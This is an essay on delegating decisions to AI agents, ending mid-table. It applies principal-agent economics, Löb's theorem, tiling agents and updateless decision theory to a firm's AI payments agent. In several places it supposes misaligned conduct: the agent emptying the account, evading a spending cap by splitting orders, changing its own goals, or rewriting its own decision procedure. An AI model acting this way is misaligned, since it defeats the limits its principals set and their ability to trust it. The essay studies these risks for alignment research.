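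The general point about reach still holds after this correction. Herrmann and colleagues give Alice three boxes and Bob the same three plus two better ones, with each box equally likely to come up. Alice and Bob have identical beliefs, values and decision rules, but she earns 0.67 on average and he earns 1.90. She could pay him any fee below 1.23 and still gain by delegating. Herrmann and colleagues note that she could even benefit from an agent trying to minimise her payoff, if its worst option was better than her best.

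### An extra act that only a misaligned agent would take

Greater reach can also make a small chance of misalignment much more serious. Suppose a right choice pays 1 and a wrong one pays 0. The principal gets it right 60% of the time on her own, and the agent identifies the right choice 90% of the time. But there is a probability *m* that the agent wants the opposite outcome, in which case it picks whatever it thinks is wrong and succeeds only by mistake, 10% of the time. Delegating is worth

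0.9(1 − *m*) + 0.1*m* = 0.9 − 0.8*m*,

which is more than 0.6 as long as *m* is below 0.375. The principal could believe there was a one-in-three chance that the agent was working against her and still be right to let it decide.

Now suppose that delegating also makes a further act available, such as emptying the firm's account, which costs the principal 10. An aligned agent never does this and a misaligned one always does. Delegating is now worth

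0.9(1 − *m*) − 10*m* = 0.9 − 10.9*m*,

and the limit on *m* falls to 0.3/10.9, or about 0.0275. The agent's beliefs and the probability that its values are bad have not changed. In the first case, the most a misaligned agent could do was get the choice wrong, which the principal does 40% of the time anyway.

Even if an aligned agent were right every time, the limit would rise only to about 0.036, whereas blocking the extra act would bring it back to 0.375. If *m* is 0.05, delegating is worth 0.86 with the act blocked and 0.355 with it available, so the owner should hand over the payments only if the act is blocked. Sometimes the same access also lets an aligned agent do more good. If it could earn the principal another 1, the limit would be 1.3/11.9, or about 0.11. Whether an agent is aligned enough therefore depends on what access it will have, and the principal can often change the access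 more easily than the agent's values.

### Restricting the agent's options

Economists have studied this kind of restriction since 1977, when Bengt Holmström posed the problem of a principal who must choose which decisions to allow a better-informed but biased agent to make. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) describes the standard version, in which the right decision θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the agent knows θ. The principal's loss from a decision *y* is (*y* − θ)², while the agent would like *y* to be θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. The principal knows *b* and can commit herself to a set of permitted decisions from which the agent must choose. The parties can't pay each other to behave differently.

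At the joinery firm, *y* might be the size of next month's timber order, which the agent always wants to be a bit too large. The best set of decisions to permit is everything up to a cap. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) shows that the cap must be the principal's own best decision, given that θ is high enough for the agent to choose the cap. An agent facing a cap *k* chooses it whenever θ is at least *k* − *b*, and the average θ in that range is (1 + *k* − *b*)/2. Setting this equal to *k* gives *k* = 1 − *b*. The cap therefore falls as the agent's bias grows, and once *b* reaches 1/2 the principal may as well decide for herself.

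She could also ask the agent what it knows and then decide. But if she took its reports literally, it would exaggerate, so in the standard model it can only convey roughly where θ lies. With a bias of 0.1, the agent can credibly report only whether θ is above or below 0.3, and she then chooses 0.65 or 0.15. When θ is exactly 0.3, the agent wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.65 and 0.15, so it has no reason to misreport. With a bias of 0.3, it can't credibly tell her anything. The table gives her expected loss under each arrangement.

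| Arrangement | Bias 0.1 | Bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal decides alone | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Principal asks for advice, then decides | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Agent decides without restriction | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Agent decides under the best cap | 0.009 | 0.054 |

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares the two middle rows in a more general model. It finds that the principal does better by delegating than by asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. It also finds that keeping a veto usually makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme. The veto result depends on the details of the model, and *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (Marino, 2007) presents a different model in which it does not hold.

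Accuracy doesn't always help in these models either. With a bias of 0.2, the principal loses 0.029 under the best cap if the agent knows θ exactly. The principal loses less, 0.021, with an equally biased agent that can tell only whether θ is above or below 0.5 and is permitted just two decisions, 0.25 and 0.75. If θ is in the lower half, this agent's ideal decision is 0.45, so it chooses 0.25. If θ is in the upper half, it chooses 0.75. The loss is smaller because the agent knows too little to act on its bias. Anesi and Seidmann found that for any intermediate bias, some less expert agent does better for the principal than the expert.

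An owner buying an AI agent probably won't know the size of its bias, or even its direction. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), in *Communication Breakdown*, found that when the bias is uncertain, asking for advice can be better than delegating, contrary to Dessein's ranking. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0.3 upwards or 0.3 downwards. A report of "high" now carries some information, since the principal can't just discount it as exaggeration. Her best response is to choose 0.66 after "high" and 0.34 after "low", for a loss of 0.058, compared with 0.090 under unrestricted delegation. Letting the agent choose anything between 0.3 and 0.7 is slightly better than either, with a loss of 0.054. Laussel and Long (2019) similarly concluded that when voters don't know politicians' preferences, a constitution should set both a floor and a cap on policy and let the politicians choose in between.

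All of these results assume that the bias is fixed, and Holmström's also assumes that the agent stays within the permitted set. With a bias of 0.3, the principal is right to delegate under a cap of 0.7. But if the agent gets round the cap, for instance by splitting one order into two, her loss rises from 0.054 to 0.090, and she would have done better to decide alone. If the agent can change its own goals, its bias could also grow, and a cap that was right for a bias of 0.1 is too loose for one of 0.3.

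### Who really decides?

In Holmström's model, the agent already knows everything relevant. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Aghion and Tirole consider what happens when people have to work to find things out. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal who keeps the right to decide but knows nothing about the options will usually approve whatever the agent proposes. The owner who clears sixty payments in five minutes has formal authority over them, but the agent has real authority.

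Their model has at least three possible projects that look identical at first, some of them bad enough that nobody would choose one blindly. The principal's favourite is worth *B* to her, and the agent's favourite is worth α*B* to her, with α between 0 and 1. Similarly, the agent gets a fraction β of its best possible payoff from her favourite. By making an effort, the principal learns all the payoffs with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. The agent's pay doesn't depend on the result. Leaving out the cost of her own effort, the principal expects

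*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

if she keeps formal authority, and

*e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB*

if she delegates it. In both cases, a party that has learned nothing accepts the other's suggestion, so authority makes a difference only when both are informed.

Suppose *B* is 1, α is 0.8 and *E* is fixed at 0.5. If the agent is also informed half the time, the principal expects 0.70 by keeping authority and 0.65 by delegating. But an agent has more reason to investigate when nobody can overrule it. Let its cost of effort be *e*²/2, as a share of its best possible payoff, and let β be 0.5. It then chooses *e* = 1 − *E* = 0.5 if the principal keeps authority and *e* = 1 − β*E* = 0.75 if she delegates. Delegating is now worth 0.6 + 0.125 = 0.725, which is more than the 0.70 she expects by keeping authority, because the agent investigates more.

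It isn't clear how far this argument applies to AI agents. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that AI systems have no significant effort costs beyond the fixed cost of developing them. If the payments agent checks every invoice just as carefully no matter who has the final say, giving it authority can't make it more diligent. The owner might still delegate to save her own time.

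Athey and colleagues focus more on how hard people work alongside the AI system. In their model, the principal gives the final say either to a human employee or to an AI system. The system learns the payoffs with probability *E*, without effort, and then picks the principal's favourite project. The employee has to make an effort to learn them, and prefers a project worth only α*B* to the principal. The formulas are the same as before, with the AI system in the principal's old position. With the same numbers, giving authority to the AI system is worth 0.70, and giving it to the employee is worth 0.725. The employee should therefore have the final say, even though the system is perfectly aligned whenever it has an answer. If *E* is at least as high as α, the system should always have the final say.

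A better AI system can make the principal worse off, because employees who expect it to decide may "fall asleep at the wheel". Without any system, the employee in this example investigates fully and the principal gets 0.80. If she hands the decision to an AI system that finds the answer 37.5% of the time, she gets only 0.69, and the system must succeed 75% of the time for her to get 0.80 again. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may prefer a less reliable system than it could have, or even one biased against its employees' interests, to keep them working.

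Both models assume limits that a capable agent might escape. Aghion and Tirole assume that α is positive, so the agent's favourite project never harms the principal, and she can safely approve it even when she is uninformed. An agent whose favourite act would leave her 10 worse off breaks this assumption. They do consider a known project that benefits the agent and harms the principal, and they suggest ruling it out in advance, or giving the principal a veto if the harm becomes apparent only later. But the principal can't forbid an act that nobody has thought of yet, and a veto is no use once the money has gone. The agent's effort also depends on its benefiting from a good project. If it could alter its own goals, or credit itself with success directly, it might have no reason to look for one. Athey and colleagues assume away most of the alignment problem by having the AI system pick the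 principal's favourite whenever it can, although in one extension it sometimes picks something worse.

### More than one principal

So far there has been one set of values to match. Suppose instead that the firm has two partners, who want different things and also disagree about the facts. At the least, they could ask for an agent whose policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is better in one partner's eyes without being worse in the other's. AI researcher Andrew Critch worked out what such an agent must do, in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), and a later version, *Servant of Many Masters* (2017). It starts with a fixed weight *w*ᵢ for each principal *i*. After observing *h*, it maximises

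Σᵢ *w*ᵢ Pᵢ(*h*) Eᵢ[*U*ᵢ | *h*],

where *U*ᵢ is that principal's utility, Eᵢ is the average taken with their beliefs, and Pᵢ(*h*) is the probability they originally gave to what the agent has now seen. The agent therefore gives more and more weight to whoever predicted its observations better.

Both partners would agree to this beforehand. Suppose the agent will have time for only one project next year, and each partner values their own project at 1 and the other's at 0. The first partner thinks there is a 90% chance that timber prices will rise, and the second thinks it is 30%. If the agent tosses a coin, each expects 0.5. If it does the first partner's project after a rise and the second's otherwise, the first expects 0.9 and the second 0.7. With equal starting weights, Critch's formula gives this policy, because a rise shifts the weights to 3 to 1 in the first partner's favour and a fall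 shifts them to 7 to 1 in the second's.

Demski's post *Seeking Collaborators* lists several remaining gaps. The result assumes that the agent knows everyone's beliefs and values, and that they all describe the world in the same terms. Principals might also gain by misreporting what they want. A Pareto-optimal outcome can still be unfair, or even catastrophic, for one of them. If the partners made the same independent forecasts every year and prices fell five years in a row, the second partner's weight would be 16,807 times the first's.

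## How can you trust an agent whose choices you cannot predict?

In the examples so far, the owner was unsure of some facts, such as whether an invoice was genuine, but she always had time to work out what the agent would believe and which act it would pick in any state of the world. In chess, both players can see the whole board, but nobody watching Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could reliably predict its next move.

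As a chess program improves, you become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that if you could predict Deep Blue's moves, you could play at least as well as it does by making those moves yourself. One reader of the page objected that anybody could predict the moves by carrying out the program's calculations by hand. That would take far too long, so the principle applies to people with limited time, which includes everyone.

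Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its exact moves when they let it play. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe that it would look for winning positions and do so effectively (Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Vingean reflection*, 2016). Under the Vingean principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, a theory of trust must not assume that the trustor can predict exactly what the trustee will do. The owner of the joinery firm can rely on a general claim, such as "the agent will check the account number before making any payment", but not on a list of next year's payments.

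### An agent that acts only on proof

Standard expected-utility theory doesn't satisfy this principle, according to a 2015 report on Vingean reflection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this work began. To value building a successor, an ordinary expected-utility maximiser has to work out what the successor would do in each situation, and by then it has done all the successor's thinking. It may not have room for all that thinking. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that an agent that is part of the world has to use models that fit inside that world.

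Proof is more promising, because a mathematician can prove that a sorting program puts every list in order without running it. MIRI did not expect real agents to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but considered proof the best available model of abstract reasoning. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) examines agents that act only when they can prove that the action meets their goal, and whether such an agent could approve a successor that reasons the same way.

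Suppose the payments agent works like this. Call a payment safe if it won't leave the firm overdrawn. The agent makes a payment only if it can prove in some formal system T that the payment is safe, and otherwise it does nothing. The vendor now offers an upgrade, agent 2, which is faster but follows the same rule and uses the same system T. Installing agent 2 is itself an act, so the current agent, agent 1, needs a proof that this is safe too. The proof would go as follows:

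1. Agent 2's code lets it make a payment only after it finds a proof in T that the payment is safe.
2. So, for every payment *p* that agent 2 makes, T proves that *p* is safe.
3. For every payment *p*, if T proves that *p* is safe, then *p* is safe.
4. So every payment that agent 2 makes will be safe.

Agent 1 can establish steps 1 and 2 by reading the code. If it also knew that agent 2 was going to pay the timber supplier £4,000, it could look for a proof about that payment and wouldn't need step 3. But agent 2 will find payments and proofs that agent 1 has never considered, so agent 1 has to accept in advance that anything agent 2 proves is true. The programmers presumably believe this, or they wouldn't have built agent 1 to act on proofs in T. Agent 1, however, has to prove it, and can only do so in T.

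### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if a system T proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "T proves φ", then T proves φ. This holds for any system that includes basic arithmetic, because such a system can represent its own sentences and proofs as numbers.

The proof uses a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if T proves *L*, then φ", or □*L* → φ. Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T can reason like this:

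1. Suppose □*L*. Since *L* is equivalent to □*L* → φ, T also proves □*L* → φ.
2. Whenever T proves a sentence, it can also prove that it does so. Hence T proves □*L*.
3. From these two results T proves φ. So □*L* implies □φ.
4. By assumption □φ implies φ, so □*L* implies φ.
5. But "□*L* implies φ" is just *L*, so T has now proved *L*.
6. Since T has proved *L*, it can prove □*L*, and with step 4 it can prove φ.

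Now let φ be the claim that a particular payment, larger than the firm's balance, is safe. If T proves step 3 of agent 1's argument for every payment, it proves that step for this one, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ. T can also prove that the payment isn't safe, so T is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, so an agent that used T could justify emptying the account.

The same thing happens with any false claim. If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ is equivalent to T being consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. A consistent T can prove □φ → φ only if it can also prove φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes this as a proof system being unable to trust itself about a statement unless it already knows the answer. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the resulting difficulty the Löbian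 obstacle.

Löb's theorem also affects theories that aren't about computer programs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that common logics of knowledge and belief satisfy the conditions that Löb's proof needs. One of them, KD45, has an axiom that a rational agent never believes a contradiction. If the agent can also form sentences about its own beliefs, Löb's theorem implies that it does believe one. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid this problem.

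### How trust runs out

The simplest remedy gives each successor a weaker system. Let T₀ be ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. T₁ adds to T₀ an axiom for each claim, stating that the claim is true if T₀ proves it. T₂ adds the same kind of axioms about T₁.

Suppose agent 1 uses T₂ and is considering whether to install agent 2, which uses T₁. The missing step is now "if T₁ proves that a payment is safe, then it is safe", which is an axiom of T₂, so agent 1 can install agent 2. A year later, agent 2 can install agent 3, which uses T₀, because T₁ has the corresponding axiom about T₀. Agent 3 can still pay any bill that it can prove safe, but it has no axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, and by Löb's theorem it can't derive one. It therefore can't approve an exact copy of itself and could only install an agent with a system weaker than ordinary set theory.

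In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) note that an agent starting with T₇ can rewrite itself only seven times. A vendor could start with a bigger number, but would still have to decide the number of generations at the outset. In their model, leaving the code unchanged also counts as choosing a successor, so the agent could use up its rewrites without improving. Each new agent also has to accept fewer proofs than the last, even though the purpose of an upgrade is usually to get a better reasoner.

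### Attempts at repair

Logicians can construct a version of T that includes the missing premise as an axiom about itself, but Löb's theorem makes that system inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show in an informal example how an agent could go wrong by trusting itself like this. The agent's only goal is that a button gets pressed at some time, and it can press the button now or wait. It reasons that if it waits, then next time it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the goal is met, so it concludes that waiting is fine. It faces the same choice at the next step, reasons the same way and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses plain ZFC can't prove that waiting is fine, so it presses the button. A good repair must therefore let an agent approve harmless successors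 without letting it put off its goal for ever.

Fallenstein and Soares studied an agent with a default act, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent takes a suggestion only if it comes with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. This protects the principal from bad suggestions as long as the proved statements are true, but the agent still can't approve a successor of the same design without the premise about that successor's proofs.

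Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an earlier design for a self-improving program, has an additional problem. It rewrites itself only if it can prove that this is better than carrying on, and carrying on means using its own proof checker again. It can't prove that the checker's system is consistent, and if the system is inconsistent, the checker might approve a perfect plan by accident. The machine therefore can't prove that any rewrite would be better.

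A more successful repair has an agent trust its successor only on certain claims. Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of true theories in which each Tₙ proves that any claim Tₙ₊₁ proves is true if it has the form "at every time *t*, such-and-such holds" and a computer can check each time separately. "The firm is not overdrawn on any day" has this form. Each generation now uses a higher-numbered theory, so the agents never run out of theories for their successors. Fallenstein and Soares extended this to comparisons of expected reward by discounting future rewards. Rewards after any given date can then add only a limited amount, so an agent can break the comparison into finite checks.

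But "every supplier gets paid eventually" doesn't have the required form, because no finite check could refute it. Neither does "the button gets pressed eventually", which the procrastinating agent relied on. The agents give up trust in open-ended promises, and they still have to switch to a new theory with each rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

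*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the new agent, agent 2, prove theorems but not act on them. Agent 1 would remain in charge, and agent 2 would only advise it. This avoids the hardest part of the problem by giving up delegation.

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) showed that working software can use a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ", by building it into HOL4, a program for constructing and checking proofs. They had to assume the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that ordinary set theory can't prove it exists. This assumption let them construct a model of HOL4's logic inside that logic and show that the logic's theorems are true in the model. As in the descending sequence, the trusting reasoner needs stronger assumptions than the one it trusts.

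### Is the definition of trust at fault?

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the problem comes from asking for a proof. Agent 1 can't prove that its own conclusions are true either, yet it acts on them. In the comments, its author adds that a definition of trust must be wrong if it prevents a logical agent from trusting itself.

The post compares the obstacle to Hume's problem of induction, which is that logic alone can't show that our reasoning about the world is reliable. A chess program that doesn't know about castling may follow its rules perfectly and still reach false conclusions about a game. Every reasoner therefore must assume without proof that its logic fits its surroundings, and revise that assumption if its predictions fail. If agent 1 already assumes this about its own proofs in T, it can assume the same about agent 2's.

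Suppose agent 1 reasons in a formal system T and adds the assumption "whatever T proves is true." This is safe if T's theorems are true, but agent 1 is now using a stronger system. It can trust agents that use T but not agents that use the stronger system, including itself. If the assumption also covers whatever the stronger system proves, Löb's theorem makes that system inconsistent. If agent 1 keeps the assumption out of its decisions, it still has no proof that installing agent 2 is safe.

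The author answered that agent 2 only needs to produce proofs in T, so agent 1 doesn't have to trust anything stronger, and that making sure agent 2 acts as promised is a separate problem. The critic thought this left out the main difficulty, which is deciding to delegate. If agent 1 can use more than T to decide, agent 2 is the weaker reasoner, as in the descending sequence. If agent 1 is also limited to T, it can't approve agent 2.

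The critic is right about the agents that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described. Those agents refuse to build equal successors because of their decision rule, and a new definition of trust doesn't change that rule. But the post is also right that people can trust an agent without proving that everything it concludes is true. The owner of the joinery firm can have good reasons for trust without such a proof, and the formal definitions of trust in the earlier sections depend on her expectations and preferences. So it makes sense to look for an agent that can also act on well-supported beliefs it can't prove.

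### From proof to probability

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, as Demski and colleagues recount. Suppose an agent has disproved some claim *F*. In ordinary logic, it can't rule out that it will also prove *F*, because ruling that out would amount to proving that its system is consistent. But if it knows that its credences in *F* and not-*F* add up to 1, it can be sure that its credence in *F* is low. It can then prove the statement "if my credence in *F* is at least 0.99, then *F* is true", because the first part is false. A probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would imply that the agent can prove *F*, which it has just disproved, so there can't be such a theorem for this agent.

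Löb's own argument fails for the agent at step 2, the step from T proving a sentence to T proving that it proves that sentence. An agent whose credence in a sentence is at least 0.99 may be almost certain that this credence is at least 0.989, or 0.9899, without being almost certain that it is at least 0.99. The gap below 0.99 can be as small as you like, but the argument works only if there is no gap.

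Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed in 2013 that credences of this kind can exist. In their system, if the agent's credence in a claim lies strictly between two fractions, the agent is certain that the credence lies between them. Let *G* be the sentence "My credence in *G* is below 0.5." If the agent's credence in *G* were 0.3, it would be certain that this credence was below 0.5, so it would be certain of *G* and its credence should be 1. If the credence were 0.7, the agent would be certain that *G* was false, so its credence should be 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except exactly 0.5. The agent is then certain that its credence is between 0.499 and 0.501, but it avoids the contradiction because it never knows its credences exactly and so can't tell whether this one is below 0.5.

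The post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* warned that this result did not resolve the Löbian obstacle. Researchers still needed a version that a computer could run and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it. Fallenstein then found that the system was subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as the proof-based systems. Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong's observation didn't include a positive result either. It removed a reason agents could not trust their successors, but did not show that they would.

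*Formalizing the presumption of independence* describes another possible solution. It considers a program that estimates quantities from arguments that may fall short of proof, and revises its estimates when it finds new arguments. Suppose the program finds an argument that there is a good argument for *X* being large. If it trusts itself, it should raise its estimate of *X* without waiting to see the second argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to forbid this, because the program can lower its estimate again if the second argument turns out to be bad, whereas a proof system can't retract a theorem. The paper claims only that this kind of self-trust is plausible.

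### Oracles that see everything

Jessica Taylor, Christiano and Fallenstein developed reflective oracles, which give probabilistic agents a full description of themselves. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than 0.5?", even about programs that consult the oracle. Suppose somebody tries to defeat the oracle with a program that submits this question about itself, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would be wrong too. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random when the probability is exactly 0.5.

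With such an oracle, agent 1 could look up how likely agent 2 is to make each payment in each situation, then calculate the expected utility of installing agent 2 as it would for any other act. It wouldn't need a general claim about the quality of agent 2's reasoning, so Löb's theorem wouldn't be an obstacle.

This makes trust easy, but only because agent 1 can foresee everything that agent 2 might do. No real computer can predict the output of every computation, including its own. Demski therefore argues that results based on reflective oracles don't meet the Vingean principle. An owner who could look up every payment the agent would make, and its result, could make the good payments herself.

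Demski has also lost interest in the proof-based approach, and now finds probabilistic results strong enough and their solutions less suspicious than the logical ones. Demski also thinks expected utility better describes how agents act, and would rather prove that a whole system is safe than have the system prove that each of its actions is safe. Demski and colleagues (2025) therefore study when expected-utility maximisers would choose not to modify themselves.

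Demski still expects reasoning like Löb's to be useful for cooperation. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it finds a proof in T that both will cooperate. If such a proof exists and they search long enough, both will find it and cooperate. T can therefore prove that if their cooperation is provable, it will happen. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that they will cooperate, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

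## Can a decision procedure give an agent no reason to change itself?

Suppose the payments agent at the joinery firm can edit its own code, and does so whenever it expects to gain. Even if its goal never changes, it may want to change how it decides, because some decision procedures do badly by their own standards in situations the agent can foresee. The owner might study the agent's procedure, hand over the payments on that basis, and a month later have an agent that uses a different procedure.

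The two best-known procedures both maximise expected utility, but they calculate it differently. Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an act by what it is likely to cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an act by how well things are likely to go given that the agent performs it.

### Procedures that recommend their own replacement

In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor puts $1,000 in a transparent box. It also puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box, but only if it predicts that you will take just that box. You can then take both boxes or just the opaque one. CDT recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what the predictor has already put in them. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because people who do that nearly always find $1,000,000 in it.

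Intuitions about which answer is rational are "notoriously divided", as the blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems* puts it. Whether an agent that uses CDT would keep using it is a separate question. CDT doesn't tile, meaning that an agent using it can have reason to stop. If the agent hears about the problem the day before the prediction, CDT itself recommends a rewrite, because becoming an agent that leaves the $1,000 causes the predictor to put in the million. With a perfect predictor, the rewrite is worth up to $999,000.

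EDT gets the million without a rewrite, but it fails in counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009. Omega, a being that predicts you perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, provided that you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = $45,

and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. Once you know that the coin has landed heads, though, paying simply costs you $10. CDT and EDT both update on that fact and refuse. Before the toss, an agent using either procedure would give up as much as $45 to turn itself into one that pays.

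Software is unusually easy to predict, because anyone with a copy can run it. Suppose a timber supplier uses the same payments agent as the joinery firm. The supplier will hold today's price for a month, but only for customers whose agent would honour the order even if the market price fell. The deal saves the firm £500 if prices rise and costs it £100 if they fall, so at even odds it is worth £200. An agent that reconsiders after a fall, and sees no penalty for cancelling, will cancel. The supplier finds this out by testing its own copy and doesn't offer the deal. Demski and colleagues make a similar point about threats. An agent that follows CDT or EDT can't credibly threaten retaliation that would leave it worse off, because when the time comes it will decide not to retaliate.

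### Deciding as you would have committed to decide

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. It tells an agent to choose the act it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. Write *f* for the agent's own policy, *u* for its utility and *p* for its prior, meaning the credences it had before it observed anything. In Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, an agent that observes *o* chooses

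*f*(*o*) = argmax_a E_p[*u* | *f*(*o*) = *a*],

where argmax_a picks out the available act *a* for which the expression is highest. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would first update its credences on *o*. UDT 1.0 uses the prior, so when Omega asks for the $10 it compares $45 with nothing and pays.

This doesn't mean that UDT ignores evidence. The response to an invoice with a new account number normally matters only when such an invoice arrives, so rating the response with the prior gives the same ranking as updating first. Demski and colleagues illustrate the difference with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin may be biased, every bias is equally likely, and Omega shows you some practice tosses. If Omega's decision depends on what you would do after seeing those same tosses, you should pay only if

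100(1 − *h*) > 10*h*,

where *h* is your updated probability of heads. That means paying when *h* is below 10/11. But suppose that Omega pays out with a probability equal to your overall chance of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses you might have seen. You should then pay whatever you saw, just as with a fair coin.

UDT 1.0 has a different weakness, which Dai noticed himself. Suppose you ask an agent to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second time, and ask again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise, and it knows these payoffs throughout. Let *q* be the agent's prior probability that its other choice is green, and suppose that its current choice doesn't affect *q*. Pressing green is worth 10*q* and pressing red is worth 5(1 − *q*), so it presses red if *q* is below 1/3. If *q*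 is 0.2, for example, green is worth $2 and red is worth $4. The agent then presses red both times and gets $5 when it could have had $10.

In 2010 Dai fixed this by having the agent choose all its responses together. Under UDT 1.1,

*f* = argmax_g E_p[*u* | *f* = *g*],

where *g* ranges over whole policies. There are four policies in the button game. Green twice is worth $10, red twice is worth $5, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing, so UDT 1.1 presses green twice. UDT 1.0 would do the same if the agent couldn't tell the two occasions apart, because a single response would then cover both.

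Suppose the UDT 1.0 agent has a third option on the first occasion, which is to press green and rewrite itself to press green next time. It would choose this option because it is worth $10, while the ordinary options are worth $2 or $4. UDT 1.0 can therefore fail to tile when an agent has trouble coordinating with itself.

### Two easy theorems

Demski and colleagues published a tiling theorem for updateless decision theory (UDT) and knew of no earlier published one. In their model, a self-modifying act forces the agent to respond in particular ways to particular observations. Each such act has a counterpart that looks the same from the outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, the counterpart of a robot rewiring itself with a soldering iron is the robot pretending to rewire itself.

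You can remove the self-modifying acts from any policy *g* one at a time by replacing each with its double and writing the forced responses directly into the policy. The result is the effective policy, eff(*g*), which behaves outwardly as *g* would but contains no self-modification. Demski and colleagues assume that this procedure always finishes and gives only one result, which rules out endless loops of modifications.

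Their first theorem needs an assumption that they call Policy Fairness. For any two policies *g* and *h*,

if eff(*g*) = eff(*h*), then E_p[*u* | *f* = *g*] = E_p[*u* | *f* = *h*].

If how well a policy does depends only on its effective behaviour, then UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy (Theorem 1). This is because, for any self-modifying policy *g*, the policy eff(*g*) has the same effective behaviour without self-modification, so it does exactly as well.

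Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 settles every response in one enormous calculation. An agent that has already worked out how to handle every invoice it could receive has no later decisions to trust. Deciding everything in advance goes against the Vingean principle, and real agents have to do some of their thinking when an invoice arrives.

Theorem 2 is about UDT 1.0, which makes each decision separately. It keeps Policy Fairness and adds Policy Coordination. Write *f*₀ for the full list of responses the agent actually gives. For any policy *g*, if

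E_p[*u* | *f* = *g*] ≥ E_p[*u* | *f* = *f*₀],

then for every observation *o*,

E_p[*u* | *f*(*o*) = *g*(*o*)] ≥ E_p[*u* | *f*(*o*) = *f*₀(*o*)].

So if another policy is at least as good overall, each of its responses must also look at least as good when the agent considers it alone. The button game breaks this assumption when *q* is 0.2, because pressing green twice is better overall but green looks worse on each occasion.

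Under both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying act. Suppose it did at some observation *o*, so that *f*₀ includes that act. Policy Fairness implies that eff(*f*₀) is as good as *f*₀ overall. Policy Coordination then implies that eff(*f*₀)'s response at *o* is at least as good as the self-modifying act. But that response isn't self-modifying, which contradicts the supposition.

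The result depends almost entirely on Policy Coordination. The agent trusts itself because the theorem assumes that it never falls into a trap like the button game, which Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable" assumption. They wanted the agent's trust to come instead from reasoning about how it will decide.

### Relying on a choice by its description

Theorem 3 comes closer. Suppose the agent observes *o* now and has to respond to a different observation, *o*′, at some other point. Write V(*a*) for the expected utility of doing *a* now, E_p[*u* | *f*(*o*) = *a*], and V(*a*, *b*) for the expected utility of doing *a* now and *b* in response to *o*′. From here on, *a* ranges only over acts that aren't self-modifying. The proof uses two descriptions of the response to *o*′:

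*S* = argmax_b E_p[*u* | *f*(*o*′) = *b*],

*J* = argmax_b max_a V(*a*, *b*).

*S* is the response that looks best on its own, and *J* is the one that belongs to the best pair of acts. The agent can understand these descriptions before it works out which acts they refer to, much as you can talk about Deep Blue's best move without knowing what it is. V(*a*, *J*) is the value of doing *a* now if the other response will be *J*, whatever *J* turns out to be.

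Let *m* be a self-modifying act available now, *d* its double, and *r* the response that it forces at *o*′. The theorem has five assumptions.

| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | *m* forces one response *r* at one *o*′ ≠ *o*, and *r* is not self-modifying | The agent can change only one of its other responses at a time, and can't force a further self-modification |
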